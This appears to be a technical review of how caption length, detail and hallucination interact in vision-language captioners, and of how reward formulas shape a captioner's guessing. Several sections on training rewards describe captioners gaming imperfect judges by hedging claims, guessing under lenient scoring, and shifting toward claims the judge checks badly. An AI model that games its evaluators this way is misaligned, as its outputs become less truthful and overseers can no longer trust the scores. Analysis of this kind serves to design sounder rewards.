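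*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) tries to control for length. Its method cut LLaVA's captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. To test whether hallucination fell only because the captions were shorter, the paper limited both the original and modified models to 64 tokens. The limit cut the original model's captions to 49.5 words on average, and 28.0% of them contained an invented object, compared with 21.5% for the modified model. But the modified model's captions were still much shorter, at about 28 words, so the control is only partial. The paper calls a fully length-matched comparison the most important missing control.

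Extra words don't always add detail. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) shows two images for which three captioners produced captions of very different lengths that answered exactly the same questions. For one image, nearly a third of an ordinary vision-language model's caption was a closing summary, and the caption included speculation that the setting was "possibly a campsite, a cabin". Its precision was 90.9%, compared with 100% for the 123-word caption from the paper's own captioner. For the other image, the two longer captions had precisions of 94.1% and 89.7%, compared with 100% for the paper's captioner. Two selected examples are weak evidence about averages, and the judge accepted at least one subjective claim from the shorter captions. But the examples do show that a developer could remove some of the extra text without reducing coverage.

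### The 2024 dispute over detail

By 2024, several researchers had found that invented objects were concentrated near the end of image captions. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024), Feng, Tang and colleagues gave two possible reasons for this, then argued that the usual metric made the effect look larger than it was.

One reason is that objects mentioned later in a caption are harder to see. Feng and colleagues had several models caption 500 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. They matched the object words in each caption to the boxes and found that the average object became steadily smaller as the caption went on. This supports the idea that captioners leave harder details until later, but the experiment didn't test whether captions were wrong more often about the smaller objects.

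The other reason is that the text a model has already written interferes with what it writes next. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote an opening sentence containing the word "several" and then counted five people. When Feng and colleagues hid that sentence from the model, its most likely count dropped to four. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training models to write concisely, cites broader evidence that a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as a caption gets longer.

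Feng and colleagues distinguish both effects from the saying "the more you say, the more mistakes you make," which would hold even if every sentence were equally likely to be wrong.

They objected to CHAIR after checking it by hand. They generated captions for 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5 and inspected the objects that CHAIR flagged as hallucinations. More than 55% of the flags were unjustified. Some occurred because the script read the text crudely, counting a passenger when a caption described seats for passengers, a car when a caption said there were no cars, and an orange when a caption mentioned orange juice. Others came from incomplete references, because the people who described the images had left out things like a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under the main object. Detailed captions contain more incidental object words and more background objects, so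 CHAIR is more likely to make both mistakes on them.

The correction is large, but probably not large enough to remove the link between length and hallucination. If 55% of the flags in InstructBLIP's long captions were also wrong, its per-object rate would fall from 27% to about 12%, still five times the uncorrected rate for its shortest captions. This check is rough because the 55% comes from a different model. The inspection also covered only the objects that CHAIR flagged. CHAIR never flags a wrong colour or action, and detailed captions mention more colours and actions.

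Feng and colleagues then tried to get detail without interference. Their method, Differentiated Beam Decoding, changes how an existing model generates text and needs no training:

1. The model writes several short statements about the image in parallel, so that no statement can influence another. The search favours statements that the model considers likely and that differ from one another.
2. The method selects up to ten statements, again balancing likelihood against difference.
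3. The model reads the selected statements, looks at the image again and combines them into one caption.

In the parallel search, a candidate statement $y_j$ receives the score

$$\log p(y_j \mid \text{image, prompt}) + \alpha \sum_{k<j} d(y_j, y_k)$$

where $d$ is higher when the model's internal representations of two statements are less alike, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference counts. Without the second term, the candidates would tend to converge on the same few prominent objects.

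Feng and colleagues replaced CHAIR with caption measures based on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. CLIP-Recall estimates how much of each image region's vector the caption's sentences can reproduce, and CLIP-Precision estimates how much of each sentence's vector the image regions can reproduce. The table compares the new method with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, on 500 Visual Genome images. The table uses the middle of the three settings that Feng and colleagues report.

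| Model | Recall, greedy | Recall, new method | Precision, greedy | Precision, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.20 | 27.08 | 26.26 | 26.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.07 | 26.48 | 28.78 | 28.87 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.86 | 26.07 | 28.07 | 28.43 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that their method adds detail while keeping hallucination low, but the changes are all smaller than one point, and MiniGPT-4's precision fell slightly. The measure can also miss small errors because CLIP, as they acknowledge, focuses on the main objects and overlooks details. A mostly accurate sentence about a kitchen might lose very little precision for one invented cup. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method adds detail without reducing accuracy. The example of the miscounted people is more useful to a developer because it shows a cause of errors that shorter captions would reduce and separately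 written statements might avoid.

### Caption length and error rates in video

Ma and colleagues make the most direct claim about video. They plotted two ratios against the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions. The detail ratio is the share of fine-grained information that a caption captures, and the hallucination ratio is the share of the caption's details that are wrong. Both rise with length, a pattern they call "co-growth".

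The hallucination ratio divides by the number of details mentioned, so it would stay flat if the captioner's error rate were constant. The plot is therefore evidence that the error rate rises with description length. However, Gemini chose how much to write about each clip. It probably wrote more about busy clips with many people and rapid cuts, which are harder to describe correctly at any length. The plot can't show whether Gemini would have made fewer errors per detail if it had written less about the same clips.

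The table below compares captioners using Ma and colleagues' results on Omni-Cloze, their fill-in-the-blank test. A blank counts as filled if the caption supplied an answer, right or wrong. The last column is calculated from the rates they report.

| Captioner | Blanks filled (%) | Wrong, % of all blanks | Wrong, % of filled blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN-13B | 4.6 | 1.3 | 28.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 8.0 | 1.4 | 17.5 |
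| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.1 | 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.8 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| video-SALMONN 2-7B | 45.5 | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 5.2 | 10.7 |
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 66.8 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Wrong answers as a share of all blanks rise almost in step with coverage, and Ma and colleagues' own Omni-Captioner has the most. They call this a natural consequence of leaving fewer blanks open. Wrong answers as a share of filled blanks show no such trend. The captioners with the lowest coverage have the highest error rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest even though its captions fill almost half the blanks. Most of the increase in wrong answers across these models therefore comes from greater coverage rather than a higher error rate. Omni-Captioner is a partial exception. Its captions fill three and a half times as many blanks as those of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model it was trained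 from, but have a somewhat higher error rate, perhaps because the additional details are harder to get right.

*EVA-Cap* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests one captioner on the same clips before and after reinforcement learning. The average caption grew from 633 to 748 tokens, while hallucinations per 1,000 tokens barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. Errors per caption therefore rose from about 5.2 to 6.1, roughly in proportion to length. But the training changed the captioner as well as the length of its captions. It might have made the captioner more accurate in general while the extra length made it less accurate, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Tokens are also a poor substitute for claims, since padding a caption with empty phrases lowers the number of errors per token.

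*EVA-Cap* also sorts captions into three length bands and compares its model's hallucination rate with that of another captioner, DiaDem. EVA-Cap has the lower rate in the two shorter bands (under 700 tokens and 700 to 1,000), and DiaDem has the lower rate in the longest. The bands don't fully control for difficulty, because the paper sorts each model's captions by their own length, so the same clip may fall into the shortest band for one model and the longest for the other.

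None of these video studies asked one captioner for short, medium and long descriptions of the same clips. A developer could run that test before choosing a reward, checking every claim against the video and recording its type and its place in the caption. If the error rate for one type of claim, such as colours, is the same in short and long captions and in early and late sentences, extra length only adds more claims. If late claims about colours are wrong more often than early ones, the developer could ask the captioner about the late ones separately, without the preceding text, to see whether that text caused the errors.

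### Differences between captioners

Even if a captioner omits less but invents more when it writes more, the ratio between the two changes may differ greatly across captioners. On the video-SALMONN 2 test set, going from VideoLLaMA2 to video-SALMONN 2 adds about one point of hallucination for every 12 points of omission avoided. Going from Omni-Captioner to video-SALMONN 2 adds one point for every four. Going from LLaVA-OneVision to Omni-Captioner lowers both rates.

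Across the 11 models in Ma and colleagues' table, the correlation between missing and hallucination rates is about 0.02, although they describe the two rates as inherently a trade-off. If the models differed only in their position on a single trade-off curve, the correlation would be strongly negative.

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 video models on ARGUS and found that models that hallucinated more also tended to omit more, with a correlation of 0.65. Average caption length had a correlation of only 0.32 with hallucination and 0.09 with omission. With so few models, chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.32. A captioner's average length is therefore a poor predictor of how much it invents. Each model's own long captions could still be less reliable than its short ones, because these figures only compare whole models.

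A model's ability seems to matter more than length. In three of the four model families that Rawal and colleagues examined, larger versions tended to invent and omit less. As models get stronger, errors about actions fall faster than errors about visual details. More capable models may also attempt harder claims. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o make slightly more errors in summary sentences than some weaker models do, because they comment on motives, atmosphere and mood, which the footage often can't confirm.

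Omni-Captioner shows how training data might improve both rates. Its captions come from a pipeline called Omni-Detective, in which a language model that cannot see or hear the clip questions tools and other models that can. It asks one question at each step. Some tools read on-screen text, and others transcribe speech. The instructions warn the language model that these sources make mistakes, and tell it to compare their answers and look for contradictions. After at most ten steps, it writes a full description.

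Over the first five or six steps, the descriptions capture more detail and contain fewer errors, because the additional text comes from additional observations. After that, the detail continues to grow but the error rate stops falling. Ma and colleagues infer that the current tools cannot fix some mistakes, however many questions the detective asks.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 15,000 of these audio-visual descriptions, which average 1,125 words, after an earlier stage on sound alone. On the video-SALMONN 2 test set, the missing rate fell from 26.3% to 17.8% and the hallucination rate from 21.7% to 10.9%. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, since both captioners have the same starting point. On Omni-Cloze, however, the share of filled blanks that were wrong rose from 13.1% to 15.6%. The first test counts events and the second counts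 fine details, so the training may have made the captioner more reliable about what happens in a clip than about small details.

### Events that complete a story

A video captioner usually sees a sample of frames and has to infer what happened between them. In the kitchen clip, it might see the woman at the tap and then at the window, and add a sip on the way to make the story smoother. It might also leave out a real event that doesn't fit the story. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, call this tendency a narrative prior. In their examples, a model invented a transition between two scenes in a resort advertisement and left out a noise meter shown in a vacuum cleaner advertisement.

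Lee and colleagues inserted unrelated clips into 1,000 videos from ActivityNet-Captions, a dataset with descriptions of each event. For every video, they chose three clips that resembled it to different degrees and made separate versions with each clip at the start, middle and end. The resulting 9,000 videos averaged 199 seconds. A language model split each caption into events and compared them with the annotated events.

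Every model made many errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. On average, 9.7% of the events in its captions were invented and 15.3% of the original events were missing. For Video-LLaVA, the rates were 52.4% and 78.2%. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL show that saying more at the same error rate can put inventions in more captions. Invented events made up 22.3% of the events for both the 7B and the 32B version. The 32B version omitted fewer of the original events (20.2% against 37.3%), but more of its captions contained at least one invented event (73.6% against 67.0%).

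A model may invent or omit events for reasons other than storytelling, so these totals don't show how many errors come from storytelling. Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison to address this. They gave three models eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. They also gave each model eight frames from the inserted clip alone. In each cell below, the figure after the arrow is for the edited video.

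| Percentage of events | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 48.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 47.9 | 24.9 → 26.6 |
| Original events omitted | 76.4 → 79.2 | 69.9 → 67.8 | 52.2 → 46.9 |
| Inserted event omitted | 80.8 → 90.7 | 68.4 → 83.0 | 56.0 → 58.4 |

Lee and colleagues take the rise in invention as direct evidence of narrative priors. The rise is consistent but small, at 1.6 to 4 points, and the experiment has no control in which the ninth frame comes from the original video. Any additional frame might give a model more to describe and more to get wrong. The last row has a larger problem, because models received eight frames of the inserted clip when it was on its own but only one when it was part of the edited video. They would probably omit the clip more often when describing the edited video, even without a bias toward a coherent story.

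When the inserted clip closely resembled the rest of the video, LLaVA-OneVision invented more and often left the clip out. It may have treated the two as a single event. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that captioners drop events that disrupt a story, because they should then omit the least similar clips most often. Video-LLaVA's errors depended more on the clip's position, and it invented the most when the clip came at the end.

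Another test asked models about 306 invented but plausible events, each paired with a real event from the same video. Models got credit only for answering both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The largest Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.8%, GPT-4o 47.1% and mPLUG-Owl3 21.2%. Accepting a plausible event when asked about it is easier than inventing one unprompted, so these scores show a weakness but don't measure how often it affects captions.

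More frames reduced both invention and omission for some models. When Lee and colleagues increased mPLUG-Owl3's input from 8 to 64 frames, its invention rate fell from 36.7% to 21.5%, its omission rate for original events from 59.6% to 37.7%, and its omission rate for inserted events from 57.2% to 33.6%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved less. Its invention rate fell from 43.1% to 34.4% at 32 frames, then rose to 36.7% at 64, and it omitted the inserted event about 75% of the time throughout. With a captioner like mPLUG-Owl3, a developer who sees many invented events has reason to try more frames before concluding that the captions are too long.

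## What each reward formula pays for an uncertain detail

Small details in a video are often uncertain. In the kitchen clip, the cup might appear in only two dark frames, and the captioner might assign a 60% probability to it being red. Some reward formulas would train the captioner to write "red" and others to leave the colour out. A developer can calculate the break-even probability for each formula before training.

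Suppose a caption makes *n* claims and the reference contains *M* facts. The claims' probabilities of being correct add up to *S*, the expected number of correct claims, so the expected precision is *P* = *S*/*n*. Adding a detail that is correct with probability *p* raises *n* by 1 and *S* by *p*.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that don't hold exactly in practice. The first is that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the details to which the captioner assigns a 60% probability are correct. The second is that every correct claim matches a different fact in the reference.

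### Break-even probabilities

Expected recall is *S*/*M*, and the new detail raises it by *p*/*M*. That is positive for any *p* above zero, so a reward based only on recall favours adding a detail even if it has only a 1% chance of being correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive in exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks examined in the paper grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

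Adding a claim changes expected precision from *S*/*n* to (*S* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is an increase only if *p* is greater than *P*, meaning that the new claim is more certain than the average claim already in the caption. Expected precision is therefore highest when a caption makes only its surest claim.

But adding obvious claims can also raise a doubtful caption's precision, just as adding trivia can lower its hallucination rate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which trained a language model to write factual answers, found a similar problem. Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both, partly because the model added general true statements barely related to the question. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in image captions by counting a claim as correct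 only if it is true and a person could point to what it describes.

With the same notation, expected F1 is 2*S*/(*n* + *M*). The new detail raises it when

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{n+1+M} > \frac{2S}{n+M}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{S}{n+M} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The break-even probability for adding a detail is half the caption's current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a corresponding result for programs that assign labels: with calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff is half the highest F1 the program can reach. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the cutoff cannot exceed 0.5. If a caption has an F1 of 0.4, adding a detail that is more than 20% likely to be correct raises its expected F1, even if the detail is probably wrong.

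Gao and colleagues reward a weighted sum, λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall, with λ set to 0.7. The new detail changes this sum by λ(*p* − *P*)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − λ)*p*/*M*, so it raises the reward when

$$p > P \times \frac{\lambda M}{\lambda M + (1-\lambda)(n+1)}$$

At λ = 1 this is the rule for precision, and at λ = 0 the threshold is zero, as for recall. For values in between, the threshold also depends on the caption's length. With 20 reference facts and a precision of 0.6, the threshold is 0.53 for a caption of five claims and 0.36 for one of 30. It falls because one doubtful claim hardly affects the precision of a long caption, while a correct claim adds as much to recall as it would in a short one. The reward therefore encourages more guessing when a captioner already writes too much. Gao and colleagues also use a length penalty, which works against this.

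A simpler formula gives +1 for each true claim and −*c* for each false one, with no denominator. The new detail then adds *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this threshold to work by Chow in 1970. Researchers now use it to train language models that can either answer a question or say "I don't know", where "I don't know" scores zero. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.5. To require a confidence of *t*, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 for 90% confidence. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although their paper prints 2.

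The reward could also subtract a penalty *o* for each reference fact that the caption omits. A correct detail then adds 1 and avoids that penalty, so the threshold falls to *c*/(1 + *o* + *c*). With both penalties set to 1, including a detail raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above one in three. A developer who adds an omission penalty should therefore expect more guessing unless the penalty for false claims rises too.

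Some published rewards combine these elements. *RefCaptioner* (2026) rewards coverage of key points and discounts it for errors on questions about the video, with a coefficient of 0.5. If an error lowers the reward by half as much as a key point raises it, adding a detail raises the expected reward when the detail is more than one-third likely to be correct. *CineCap* (2026), which trains a captioner to describe camera work, scores accuracy and comprehensiveness and adds a bonus for making about the right number of claims, but only if the caption is accurate enough. One false claim can remove the whole bonus from a caption near the accuracy limit, so a detail may need a higher probability of being correct in that caption than in one well above the limit.

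### Ten details and five rewards

Suppose the reference has ten facts and the captioner could mention ten details, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each row of the table shows the caption with the highest expected reward.

| Reward | Details kept | Least likely detail kept | Expected true | Expected false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10 | 0.1 | 5.75 | 4.25 |
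| F1 | 7 | 0.4 | 5.15 | 1.85 |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | 5 | 0.7 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall | 4 | 0.8 | 3.55 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With the +1/−1 reward, the sixth detail is exactly at break-even, so keeping it makes no difference to the expected score.

F1 only weakly discourages extra guesses. Adding an eighth detail that is 70% likely to be false lowers expected F1 from 0.6059 to 0.6056. Writing all ten details instead of seven more than doubles the expected number of false claims but lowers expected F1 only from 0.61 to 0.58. With the +1/−1 reward, writing all ten instead of the best five cuts the expected score from 3.5 to 1.5.

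The weights can change the result as much as the choice of formula. A weighted sum keeps one detail at λ = 0.9, five at λ = 0.5 and eight at λ = 0.3. With a penalty of 0.5, the reward per claim keeps the same seven details as F1. With a penalty of 3, it keeps the same four as the weighted sum at λ = 0.7.

These matches don't hold for harder clips. Suppose bad lighting halves all ten probabilities. This also halves expected recall, precision, F1 and the weighted sum for every possible caption, so the best choice of details under each stays the same. The caption with the highest expected F1 still includes seven details, but on average about 2.6 are now true and 4.4 false. Under the +1/−1 reward, the best caption includes none of the details, because none has a better than even chance of being true.

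F1 and the weighted sum can encourage a captioner to write a full description of a clip it can barely make out, whereas a fixed penalty can make an empty caption the best response. Gao and colleagues set precision to zero for an empty caption so that it can't score well by making no errors. A developer using a fixed penalty might instead accept short captions for poor footage if whoever uses the captions can tolerate the missing detail.

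### Details the captioner cannot tell apart

The ten-detail example assumes that the captioner can distinguish risky details from safe ones. If it can't, every detail has the same probability of being correct. Expected precision is then the same at any length, while recall rises with each added detail, so F1 and the weighted sum are both highest when the caption includes everything, even if each detail is only 10% likely to be correct. Under the fixed penalty, the best caption includes either everything or nothing, depending on whether that shared probability is above the threshold.

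Lipton and colleagues proved the result for F1 and also observed the behaviour in practice. Their program assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. They chose each term's cutoff to maximise that term's F1, then averaged the scores over all terms. The program had little evidence for some rare terms, so their cutoffs fell almost to zero. It then assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

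A caption reward could create the same problem if it calculated F1 separately for objects, actions and camera movement. If a captioner's F1 were 0.7 for objects and 0.2 for camera movement, a detail about an object would need a 0.35 probability of being correct to be worth including, but a detail about a zoom would need only 0.1, so the captioner would have the most reason to guess about the things it describes worst. Tang and colleagues instead pool all kinds of fact into one F1, so every detail in a caption has the same threshold. However, a type of fact with few entries in the reference then has little effect on the total.

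### True details that the reference omits

If the judge is given only the reference caption, a detail earns credit when it is true and listed there. Suppose the current F1 is 0.4, close to the leading models' scores on DREAM-1K, so a detail is worth including only if its chance of credit is above 0.2. In the kitchen clip, the captioner is 90% sure that the woman wipes her hand on her apron, but annotators mention only 20% of such details when they occur. The chance of credit is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the best caption leaves the detail out.

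Suppose the captioner is only 25% sure that the woman walks to the window rather than to a door, but annotators always say where a person goes. The guess has a 0.25 chance of credit, so the reward favors including it. The captioner does better by making this claim, which is probably false, than by making one that is almost certainly true. Raising the penalty for unmatched claims wouldn't fix this, because the guess would still be more likely to earn credit than the near-certain claim (0.25 versus 0.18).

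Gao and colleagues also check claims against the video, and they give half credit for true claims that the reference lacks. A caption with ten claims, four true and in the reference and six false, has an F1 of 0.4 against a reference with ten facts, as before. Gao and colleagues' reward is also 0.4 if there is a single category of claims and no length penalty. Half credit reverses the choice here, because adding the wiped hand raises the expected reward to 0.420, while adding the guess about the window lowers it to 0.398.

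It doesn't make every true detail worth adding, however. If a caption has five claims that all match the reference, its reward is 0.85. A sixth claim that is certainly true but missing from the reference lowers that to 0.80, and a false one lowers it to 0.73. An accurate captioner still gains from leaving out details that annotators seldom mention. Gao and colleagues intend this, because they want to favour important content over trivia. How much these omissions harm the captions depends on how well the reference shows what is important, which may differ between film clips and, for example, footage for training robots.

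### False details that the judge accepts

The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so a captioner can gain from any false claim that the judge lets through. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. These rates are illustrative, but even experienced judges make mistakes on individual claims, as the *ClaimDiff-RL* audit found. A detail that is 30% likely to be true then passes with probability

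$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.495$$

The detail is more likely than not to be false, yet with a penalty of 1 its expected reward is only slightly below zero. In the ten-detail example, maximizing the +1/−1 reward now means keeping seven details instead of five, which raises the expected number of false claims from 0.75 to 1.85. If the judge made the same errors when matching claims to the reference, maximizing F1 would mean keeping all ten.

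If the judge accepts a share *a* of false claims and rejects a share *b* of true ones, a detail that is true with probability *p* passes with probability *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, a penalty of 1 gives an actual break-even probability of about 0.31. The developer would need a penalty of about 1.67 to restore it to 0.5.

This correction requires the judge's error rates for the kinds of claim the captioner is unsure about. A judge might reject an invented cat on an empty windowsill every time but often accept an invented sip from a cup. A penalty based on the average error rate would then be too high for cats and too low for sips. Training also rewards the captioner for shifting towards claims the judge checks badly, so rates measured on its earlier captions may become out of date.

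A captioner unsure of a cup's colour could also write "a possibly red cup" instead of omitting the colour. If the judge accepts hedged claims, the captioner can get credit for a guess with little risk of a penalty. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts hedging as an error when the image supports a definite claim. It also multiplies the whole reward by a factor that shrinks as the number of vague phrases rises above a limit based on the caption's length. This discourages hedged guesses, but it could also discourage an honest "possibly" when the image is unclear.

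### What changes during training

These thresholds describe the best caption when the probabilities are known, but GRPO doesn't have access to them. In any one video the cup either is red or isn't, and writing "red" has a good or bad result accordingly. The captioner's behavior can come to match the threshold only over many videos, as it learns how often similar guesses succeed. Each score also reflects any other errors in the same caption.

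GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that could answer a question or abstain. Suppose five of eight answers are right and three are wrong. Whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers an advantage of about +0.77 and the wrong ones about −1.29. The size of the penalty cancels out whenever a group has only two different rewards.

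This matters less for captions, because a group usually has more than two reward values. If the captions differ in both true and false claims, a larger *c* still changes which ones score best. But if they differ only in the number of false claims, *c* cancels. The same can happen with a rare detail. If seven captions have equal rewards and the eighth adds one claim, that caption's advantage is about +2.65 if the claim is true and −2.65 if it is false, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that this moves the threshold to 0.5 when a group contains at most one answer and the rest are abstentions.

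He and colleagues still subtract the mean but no longer divide by the standard deviation. They also scale down the rewards at high confidence targets to keep training stable. With their method, a 4-billion-parameter model asked for 90% confidence abstained on about 49% of questions, compared with 19% when asked for 10%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy still fell short of 90%, so the theoretical threshold doesn't guarantee accuracy.

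When a reward has several parts, Ye and colleagues normalise precision, recall and writing quality separately within each group before adding them. They object that summing first gives a precise but incomplete caption the same advantage as a complete but less precise one if their totals are equal. The developer may have intended this, so it isn't necessarily a fault. Separate normalisation also changes the weights from video to video. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 across a group and recall has one of 0.2, equal weights after normalisation are like using λ = 0.8 before it. The break-even probability then depends partly on how much the captions in the group vary.

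A large penalty can also make a model too cautious. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate language models with different penalties for wrong answers. On mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.39% of problems. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, so judging that penalty at step 80 would have been misleading.

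Che and colleagues give a reason why a model might abstain even on questions it can answer. If answering every question loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, on easy and hard questions alike. In their tests, within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could still solve. A captioner might cut details of every kind before it learns which ones are unreliable. It isn't clear how closely this carries over, because a captioner makes many small choices and has no single "I don't know" response that ends the caption.

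The assumption of calibrated probabilities is also doubtful. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that rewarding only correct answers often makes calibration worse. They counter this by having the model state its confidence and adding a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome.

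A captioner can learn from a claim-based reward without stating accurate percentages, because the reward depends on whether a detail is right, not on the stated confidence. If details it rates as 70% certain are right only 40% of the time, a penalty of 1 will on average discourage them. The captioner still needs some way to tell its likely errors from its likely successes.

Training may also change the probabilities by improving how the captioner uses the frames. *ClaimDiff-RL* and *RefCaptioner* both kept the visual encoder fixed during reinforcement learning, so any such gain would have to come from how the rest of the model used the encoder's output. Better perception can raise the reward more than a better choice of details. In the ten-detail example, the best selection has an expected +1/−1 reward of 3.5. If the captioner learned to recognise the details rated 0.5 and 0.4 correctly 80%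 of the time, including both would raise the expected reward to 4.7.

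## What happens when the reward favours coverage

The break-even arithmetic implies that a captioner should write more and guess more when its reward favours coverage and penalises errors only lightly. In training runs, captioners do write more, but it is harder to say whether they also guess more because few of the studies counted false claims.

### Questions answered from the caption alone

CapRL, an image captioner, and its 2026 extension to video, *CapRL++*, start from the idea that a good caption lets someone who can't see the video answer questions about it. The main reward works as follows:

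1. Two large vision-language models write multiple-choice questions about each image or video. Some of the video questions concern timing, such as when a man first opens a blue door. Others concern people, objects and actions.
2. A filtering model tries each question with and without the video. A question stays only if the model gets it right with the video and wrong without it, which removes questions that general knowledge could answer.
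3. The captioner, which has no access to the questions, writes a group of captions.
4. A language model that receives only the caption answers eight randomly drawn questions, with the options in a new order each time. The share of right answers is the reward.

Two smaller terms, with weights α and β, complete the total:

$$R = R_{\text{answers}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}}$$

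The format term scores the timestamps that video captions should carry. Half of it is the share of timestamps that are valid. A timestamp is invalid if, for example, the event ends before it starts. The captioner gets the other half if the start times never go backwards. A program computes the term from the text alone, so an invented event with a valid timestamp scores as well as a real one.

The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. This limit is loose, since 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words and most of the training clips last less than 30 seconds. Without it, though, captions kept growing until more than 30% ran past the maximum length. These longer captions did about as well on video benchmarks as the shorter ones from training with the limit, so most of the extra text was probably redundant, as *CapRL++* also concludes.

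None of the three terms checks the caption's claims one by one. Suppose the questions about the kitchen clip cover the cup's colour and where the woman carries it. A caption that also includes an invented cat on the windowsill leads to the same answers and earns the same reward. The cat would lower the reward only if it confused the answering model, as an invented second cup might. The cat doesn't raise the reward either, but the captioner has no access to the questions in advance, so it does best by mentioning anything that might come up, and it is not penalised for false details that no question covers.

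A false detail lowers the reward less than one might expect, even when a question covers it. With four options, a caption that leaves out the cup's colour still gives the answering model a 25% chance of guessing it. If the caption names a colour that is correct with probability *p*, the chance of a right answer is about *p*, so naming the colour raises the expected reward whenever *p* is above 0.25. The true threshold may be lower, because the filter keeps questions that a model got wrong without the video, and the answering model may tend to make the same wrong guesses. If the caption names a colour that isn't among the options, the answering model has to guess anyway, so the error lowers the reward no more than leaving the colour out would.

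The training also needs very few questions per video. With one, a 4-billion-parameter captioner's average score on three video tests rose from 39.7 to 45.2. With eight, it reached 46.5. A single question can check only one or two claims in a long caption, but across thousands of videos the questions cover many topics. A captioner that often gets colours wrong will therefore lose reward for it eventually, but it won't lose reward for inventing the kinds of details that no question covers.

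### Higher recall and lower precision on video

*CapRL++* compares its video captioner with the model it started from, Qwen3-VL-4B, on two video caption benchmarks, DREAM-1K and CaReBench. CaReBench scores actions and objects separately.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 | 48.6 → 58.5 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 | 36.9 → 51.5 |
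| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 | 43.6 → 61.7 |

These DREAM-1K scores cannot be compared with those in earlier sections, because Gemini-3-Flash rewrote the references in more detail and the judge was more lenient towards plausible details that the original references lacked.

F1 rises by 10 to 18 points, but it doesn't show how the number of unsupported claims changed. If the number of correct claims grew in proportion to recall, the trained captioner makes about 2.5 times as many unsupported claims per caption on DREAM-1K and about three times as many on CaReBench. Under the same assumption, 59% to 67% of the added claims were correct, compared with 80% to 89% of the original model's claims. So the captioner was guessing more, but its added claims were still correct much more often than the 25% that the reward requires.

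*CapRL++* calls the lower precision a natural trade-off. It concedes "occasional hallucinations" but says many of the unmatched details are valid and missing from the references. That is probably true of some of them, particularly on CaReBench, where precision fell further. It is less convincing for DREAM-1K, where denser references and lenient matching should already have kept many valid details from going unmatched. A lenient judge could also have accepted plausible invented details, in which case the real loss of precision would be larger.

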